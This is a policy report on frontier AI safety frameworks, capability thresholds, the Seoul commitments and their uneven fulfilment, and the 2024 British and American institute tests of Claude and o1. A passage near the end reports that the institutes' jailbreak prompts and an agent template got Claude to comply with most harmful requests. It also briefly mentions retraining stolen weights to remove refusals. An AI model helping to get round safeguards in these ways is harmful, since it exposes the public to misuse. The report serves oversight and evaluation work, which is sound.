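# Capability thresholds and government AI safety institutes in voluntary AI safety commitments

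## Capability thresholds, voluntary commitments and government testing institutes

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI company promises to act. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) began publishing these thresholds in 2023. The thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the same year, the British and American governments founded institutes to test frontier models. Most of this is voluntary, since the companies chose their own thresholds and the institutes test what the companies agree to show them.

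Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, most of them following a pledge that sixteen firms made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and advises on such policies.

### If-then commitments

Frameworks usually make promises as if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will already have safeguard Y in place. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses chemical and biological weapons as an example. Few people know how to make these weapons, and anyone else would need an expert adviser, but a good enough chatbot might fill that role.

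The company chooses a tripwire, a capability that triggers required safeguards. In the Carnegie example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company may then offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

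Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from theft are each weak safeguards without the other. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Even if a company prevented every jailbreak, a thief with the weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same promise. A signatory who expects the dangerous capability next year expects to need the safeguards by then, while one who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond some tests. But the commitments only work if testers can determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is hard to do.

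The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training basic equipment and the model, and ask them to make a weapon. A control group would try without the model. The difference between the groups' results would be the uplift, meaning how much the model improves people's performance. Nobody can run this experiment, since it involves making and releasing weapons. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. When Carnegie published its primer, researchers usually used the much cheaper method of asking the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering those questions is easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that fails is probably no use as an adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be useful. Companies therefore learn less from these tests as their models improve.

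A low score can also mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompting and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) partly allowed for this by counting a dangerous ability as present if extra work costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost would bring it out. Another precaution, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a buffer, is to apply the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

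Among the thresholds that METR collected, Anthropic's is met if a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon of this kind. OpenAI's is met if a model could give "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. If companies measured help against whatever was already on the market, each could approve a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic ruled this out in 2023 by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. But test results cannot settle what "significantly" means, so somebody has to make that judgement. A few thresholds are more exact. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, success on 50% of a listed set of tasks counted as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive on its own. That threshold is easier to check, but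 its value depends on whether the tasks are the right ones.

### Capability, risk and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives that companies could have used.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

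A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and puts extra duties on the model's provider. President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

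Compute is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data or a better design can make a model more capable with no increase in compute. A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Risk is what people care about, but it is hard to estimate, because a company would have to know how many people want to commit an attack, how skilled they are, whether they would use its model and how well prepared society is. Capability is a compromise between the two, since it tracks danger better than compute does and a company can test for it in-house.

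Koessler and colleagues accept the compromise for now, with reservations. In their example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. A capability threshold doesn't require the company to state that figure, so nobody can dispute whether it is too high. The company might also tolerate far more risk in one field than in another without noticing. A threshold that considers only whether harm is possible, and not how likely it is, may also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They add that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should bear. When they wrote, in June 2024, companies did not appear to have decided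 how much risk was acceptable. The distinction between risk and capability thresholds has blurred a little since then. Google DeepMind's capability threshold for weapons, in the version that METR quotes, refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", which describes a risk.

### Origins in 2023

The first collective commitments, made in July 2023, contained no capability thresholds. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased weights and to publish reports on new models. The pledges covered only models more powerful than any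 then released, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same matters took effect. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. On 19 September, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten several times. It drew on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and paired each level with safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. In November, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit and founded its AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration announced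 an American one.

In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive explained the policy to the governments at that summit. He said that AI developers, unlike car makers, have to worry that each new model might spontaneously acquire a dangerous capability, because AI's general improvement is predictable but the emergence of a particular skill is not. The policy therefore requires frequent tests. He called scaling policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and hoped that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes.

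### The developer, the institute and the private evaluator

The developer has by far the strongest position, since it writes the framework, trains the model, holds the weights and runs most of the tests. It may also publish a risk report, which describes the risks its models pose and explains why it judges them acceptable. A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under an ordinary threshold, the company adds safeguards once tests indicate danger, but a safety case shifts the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that the system is safe. Amodei expected that Anthropic would probably need something like a safety case for its more advanced models.

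The British institute, AISI, has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explains that the government wanted it because most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results, and because some tests need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments have. According to the paper, AISI is not a regulator. It shares information with companies voluntarily, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The trade body techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation, and publish only selected results.

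The American counterpart is a small centre within NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. It is best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it again in 2026. It too works by agreement with developers. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its legal status was still unsettled in June 2026, when a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*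 (2026).

Without legal powers, an institute can't demand a model, block a release or order a company to fix the problems it finds. It can test the models it receives, tell the company about weak points and warn its own government. This testing is still useful. NIST notes that companies often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Much of the work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release, when repairs are still fairly easy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

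They also observe that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access to models, and that this access has been under threat. This is awkward for a public body, because the public wants those same companies' promises checked. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sided with the critics. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in Britain's arrangements, along with the absence of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to stop.

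Private evaluators and auditors also need the company's consent. Evaluators test the model or its safeguards, and auditors check whether the company followed its own rules. METR has done some of both for Anthropic. In 2026 it published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work can go deeper than a test of the finished product.

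### Three questions for every case

Developers nearly always set their own capability thresholds. Even California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, lets them define the thresholds. For each commitment, it therefore helps to ask whether the company set the threshold before it had a model close to reaching it, and how freely the company could change it afterwards.

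The second question is who decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. The testers do not always make that decision. An institute may report that a model does well on biology questions, while the company's executives judge whether that amounts to "significant" help.

A company can announce that it has crossed its own capability threshold and still have filters that someone could break in an afternoon. Outsiders with access to the model can test the filters by trying to break them, but they learn very little from that access about how well the company guards the weights. To check that, somebody would have to inspect the company itself.

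## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' record

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted. They included the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China, now called Z.ai. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. Companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework showing how they were meeting the commitments.

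### What the companies promised

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then has to assess whether its models have breached them, monitor how close they are to doing so, explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations it would not tolerate. A company may base its thresholds on estimates of risk, the safeguards already in place or the setting in which people use the model, as well as or instead of capabilities. The definitions add a stricter condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Wording such as "significant help" makes that assessment difficult.

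Paragraph III, on safeguards, is less demanding. The company has to explain how it will identify and apply measures that keep risks within its thresholds, including changes to the model's behaviour and "robust" security for unreleased weights. The paragraph sets no minimum standard for either measure, so the company decides how effective each has to be.

Paragraph IV allows signatories to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest commitment in the document, and on its face it covers training as well as release. But its force depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself, and each company also judges its own remaining risk. The preamble also lets a company change its approach later,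 as long as it announces the change publicly and gives its reasons.

Signatories promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, and the commitments set no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model.

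Governments appear in four of the eight paragraphs, and each time the wording lets the company limit their role. When assessing risk, companies should consider the results of tests by outsiders, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They should define thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". They should share details too sensitive for the public with those same trusted actors, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company could comply by truthfully saying that they take no part.

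A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, that is the United States. Britain helped broker the commitments and had the better-funded institute, but the commitments gave it no special claim to information from any of those six companies.

At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government. Such thresholds could have given the companies an outside standard, since paragraph II tells them to align with relevant international agreements. There was already reason to doubt how much voluntary commitments would achieve. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from that April that, of four developers who had agreed at the previous summit to let AISI test their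 models before release, three had yet to do so. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days after that date, The Midas Project (2025), a civil-society group that had tracked the pledge, reported that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every component of it. Its examples included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft, so the group did not consider publishing a document sufficient.

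METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had at least eleven entries by March. In December 2025 it had twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the sixteen original signatories, and two were among the four that joined later. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR put neither on its list of frameworks for severe risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to keep their commitments, including all three Chinese companies.

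The total has probably changed little since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, graded nine companies, including two of the missing signatories, Z.ai and Mistral. Neither had published a full framework. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that such grading penalises open-source developers. It releases its weights, so the businesses that use its models decide how to deploy them and which controls to add. That is a reasonable complaint about an index, but the Seoul text, which Mistral signed, contains no exemption for open models.

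Supporters of the pledge can still point to an effect. When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, it had only three to compare. Over half of the twelve that existed by late 2025 had appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This suggests that the deadline prompted companies without a framework to write one, even though nobody could have fined them for missing it.

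The contents of the documents vary more. METR checked only whether each of the twelve contained certain common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of weights. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) give both, as a promise "not to develop or deploy" seems to require, and Cohere gives neither.

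The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 four of the six companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best-documented example.

### Grading the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve documents in a way meant to separate firm commitments from vague ones, which counting elements cannot do. The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework could earn from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with fewer marks for "we may consider" than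 for "we will".

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. These are low scores against a deliberately aspirational standard, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop what other industries built up over decades. A more telling figure is 51%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It compares companies with what some AI company has already put in writing rather than with the nuclear industry. Even so, 24 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal with little sacrifice. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest: SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

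All the companies in the study scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify, although the signatories had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess a breach. The study also found that two companies weakened their frameworks while it was under way, without clear justification. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". It also let the company base deployment decisions partly on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. If the companies gave no adequate reasons, they fell short of the preamble to the Seoul commitments, which lets approaches evolve only if signatories explain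 why.

xAI's case is the more troubling. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. METR nonetheless counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, because the final version still has numerical ones of some kind.

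The study assessed only the companies' documents, so it would score a company with good practices but sparse paperwork too low and one that ignored its own detailed policy too high. It also graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, uses a panel to grade companies. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks, and each chose how much weight to give them. In the institute's December 2025 assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received C+ for their frameworks. By summer 2026, Anthropic had risen to B- and Google DeepMind had fallen to C, while OpenAI's grade was unchanged. Meta rose from D+ to C- over the same period, and xAI fell from D+ to D.

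Anthropic's grade improved in the same months that it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, a change the index recommends reversing. An averaged grade can hide the loss of the most important promise. The grades also cover more than frameworks, since Z.ai and Alibaba had not published one but received a D-, largely because of Chinese regulation. Axios cautions that several of the graders share the institute's long-standing concern about catastrophic risk.

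The best evidence on the earlier White House pledges of 2023 comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

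Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't disclose, which is often sensible. Others, as the researchers point out, largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Companies scored best, at 92%, on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content, but that figure is inflated because those that made no audio or images passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the American institute. The scores thus measure how far the public could tell that companies had kept their promises, and nobody had set up a way to find out more. They are also nearly two years old and predate most of the frameworks.

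The table sets the three gradings side by side for every company that appears in at least two of them.

| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Content of framework, late 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
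| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | not a signatory | 16% | D |

The percentages in the first two columns aren't comparable. A company could earn a point towards its White House score for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whereas the framework study compared the company's policy with mature safety practice elsewhere. The companies' ranking varies less between columns than their scores do, and Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead in every column.

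### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

These gradings do not show whether a company broke its word on a particular occasion. The most public attempt to establish this concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 and advertised as beating its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually report how they built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this appeared to break the White House pledge, in which Google had promised a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

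On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who headed the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch, after gathering user feedback from a limited release. But days before she spoke, according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

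The model card came out 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific tests. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The company mentioned outside testers without naming them and would not confirm whether AISI was among them.

On 29 August sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, called the delay a "failure to honour" the pledge and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to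 define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with the dates.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said that AISI and other outsiders had tested its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. The company also gave TIME the names of three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It then said that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 only after the model's release on 25 March.

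Whether AISI evaluated the model before deployment therefore depends on what "deploy" means, which the Seoul text does not define. AISI was late if deployment begins when anyone can use the model, but it may have been early if deployment begins with the production launch, even though hundreds of millions of people already had access. The ordinary meaning of the word supports the parliamentarians. A malicious user can do as much damage with an experimental model as with a finished one, and a test done after public release cannot protect anyone in the time before it.

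Their case for an outright breach is weaker. Paragraph I obliges companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google maintained that it had done so internally. Companies are to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", so they have no duty to call in AISI first. The promise to report publicly has no deadline, so a model card that comes three weeks or even three months late does not clearly violate it. The letter's complaint about the unnamed testers has a firmer basis, because paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, though it does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. Google gave the public a fuller answer in August, five months after the release.

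The White House wording was less favorable to Google on one point, because it referred to public releases, and a product open to every free user is public however it is labeled. But the researchers who later scored those pledges had to write their own tests of compliance, because the companies and the White House had not agreed on any.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some of its other models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition gives this argument some support, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Google could hardly have made the same argument, because it was advertising Gemini as the leading model. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report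 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Like Google, it said that it had tested the product before release. xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The parliamentarians' proposed definition would have settled the argument over the "experimental" label, though it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Someone would also have had to apply the definition, and the Seoul commitments name no body that can hear a complaint, demand the test records or rule on whether a company has kept its promise.

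## The joint British and American tests of 2024

In late 2024, AISI and CAISI, then called "UK AISI" and "US AISI", tested two models before their release and later published their methods and scores. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The Claude results were the first that the two institutes had shared from parallel tests of one model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. A few months later, Google gave AISI its Gemini 2.5 model only after the public could use it.

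### How the institutes tested a model

The published accounts don't give the number of days the testers had. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both mention only "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives rough times for testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If they find something worrying, staff spend a week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards. The most thorough assessments can include uplift studies and take several weeks. AISI described this as the system it was working towards, so the 2024 tests may not have followed it closely.

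To save time, AISI staff write, review and approve the experiments and draft the report before they receive the model, much as scientists do when they preregister a study. They also use code names for each company and exercise to keep information about an unreleased model within the testing team.

Once they had access to Claude, staff at both institutes began with a development set, a group of practice tasks that did not count towards the score. They read the model's attempts to see whether something other than lack of ability was holding it back, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool, and fixed the problems they found. This stage is called elicitation, and staff had limited time for it. They then ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

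In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools, and the model replied with a command. The program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output in the next message. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. For example, CAISI allowed o1 100 messages for each hacking task.

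The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text, usually a random string, hidden in a target system. A computer can score these. Each model had ten attempts at each task, and the main results count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real hacker could also keep trying. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts rated the challenges' difficulty on a scale that ran from the skills of a technically minded non-expert to those of a well-resourced state.

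On a few tasks, AISI's testers also gave Claude hints or corrected its steps when it got stuck, to find the least help it needed to succeed. An attacker would probably help the model in the same way, and a purely automated test would not show what it can do with that help.

### What they found

The table gives the main scores, each next to the score of the best comparison model in the same test. The institutes compared Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

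| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These scores are now out of date, and even at the time they showed no large advance. The only clear gain was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved.

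The o1 scores are also hard to interpret, because the version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and had to run the full set twice. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. AISI added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of the model's hacking ability. Small differences between scores mean little in any case, since AISI gave the upgraded Claude 36% on apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% in December, when the set had 13 tasks instead of 14.

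For biology, CAISI relied on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. Without extra tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With software for handling genetic data, it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The questions covered ordinary research and not knowledge of weapons, so the results could not show whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a weapon, which is the criterion in Anthropic's threshold. AISI did its own biology testing on both models but published none of it.

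The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude, and both got past them in most cases. AISI reused an attack prompt it had developed against the previous version, without changing it. Claude complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first try and with 98% within five tries. The attack barely affected the quality of Claude's answers, as accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. When Claude worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions, and noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

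Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the model. Releasing it did not break an if-then commitment, because no capability threshold triggered new safeguards until 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results raised alarming questions about AI safety and showed the importance of CAISI's work. The group was right about the value of the test, which gave the public a quantified government finding that a leading company's filters failed.

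### Who did what

Both companies ran their own safety tests and decided for themselves when to release their models. The documents they published at release said little about the institutes' work. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test in one sentence and a separate assessment by METR in the next. OpenAI noted that the institutes had tested a version of o1 and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published their own summaries four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, so early users had to rely on the companies' accounts.

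The institutes drew on specialists from across government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In Britain, the Home Office advised on a private collection of 115 criminal requests, and AISI used some of them to attack Claude's safeguards. AISI also had access to secret information, which was one reason it was founded.

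Neither institute approved the models. Both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". AISI explained that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

The institutes supplied evidence, but the companies set the capability thresholds and decided whether their models had crossed them. AISI hoped eventually to attach a set of tests to each threshold and to define in advance which results would count as crossing it. In 2024, however, the institutes compared each model with others already on the market. Such comparisons are a sensible way to spot a sudden jump in capability, but they are little help in judging whether a model has reached an absolute level of danger. Anthropic had also deliberately left rival models out of its own baseline.

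### The case for the tests and the objections

AISI's first argument for outside testing is that developers have a conflict of interest. They want their models to look safe, and they also choose which risks to examine. An independent tester can examine risks the developer has not, and its warnings to the government are useful even if the developer ignores every finding.

Developers can also fix the weaknesses that testers report, and some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved since 2024. AISI later found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did for another released six months earlier. AISI did not show how much of the improvement came from its own testing, and the companies had other reasons to strengthen their filters.

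Critics complained about short, shallow access even before the joint tests. AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's brief account that the institute had received only minimal access. That inference rests on what Anthropic did not say, so it may be wrong. The post also warned that users, with far more time and with techniques not yet invented, might draw out dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. The institutes conceded that users would probably find ways to get better performance from Claude and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and more attempts might have raised the scores.

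Short tests are better at exposing weak safeguards than at establishing that a model is below a capability threshold. A tester who breaks a filter in an afternoon has proved that it can be broken, but one who fails to get dangerous help from a model in two weeks might have succeeded with more time.

AISI's proposed remedies mostly depend on the companies. It asked for a version of each model trained to be helpful without refusing, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to train the model further for particular tasks. It wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and guarantees that the company would not log its test questions. It also considered doing most of its work on a similar model available earlier, although nobody knew how similar the two needed to be.

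Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has good reasons to withhold some things, since a working jailbreak or a detailed biology test could help an attacker. Canada's institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", which means being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details. But that principle doesn't obviously justify withholding the number of days of access, or a general statement of whether AISI's biology results were worrying.

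The institutes still depend on developers' goodwill. AISI presents itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it still described itself as "not seeking to mandate requirements". Partnership probably makes companies more willing to share unreleased models and discuss their weaknesses, but it did not prevent an interruption to British access in 2026.

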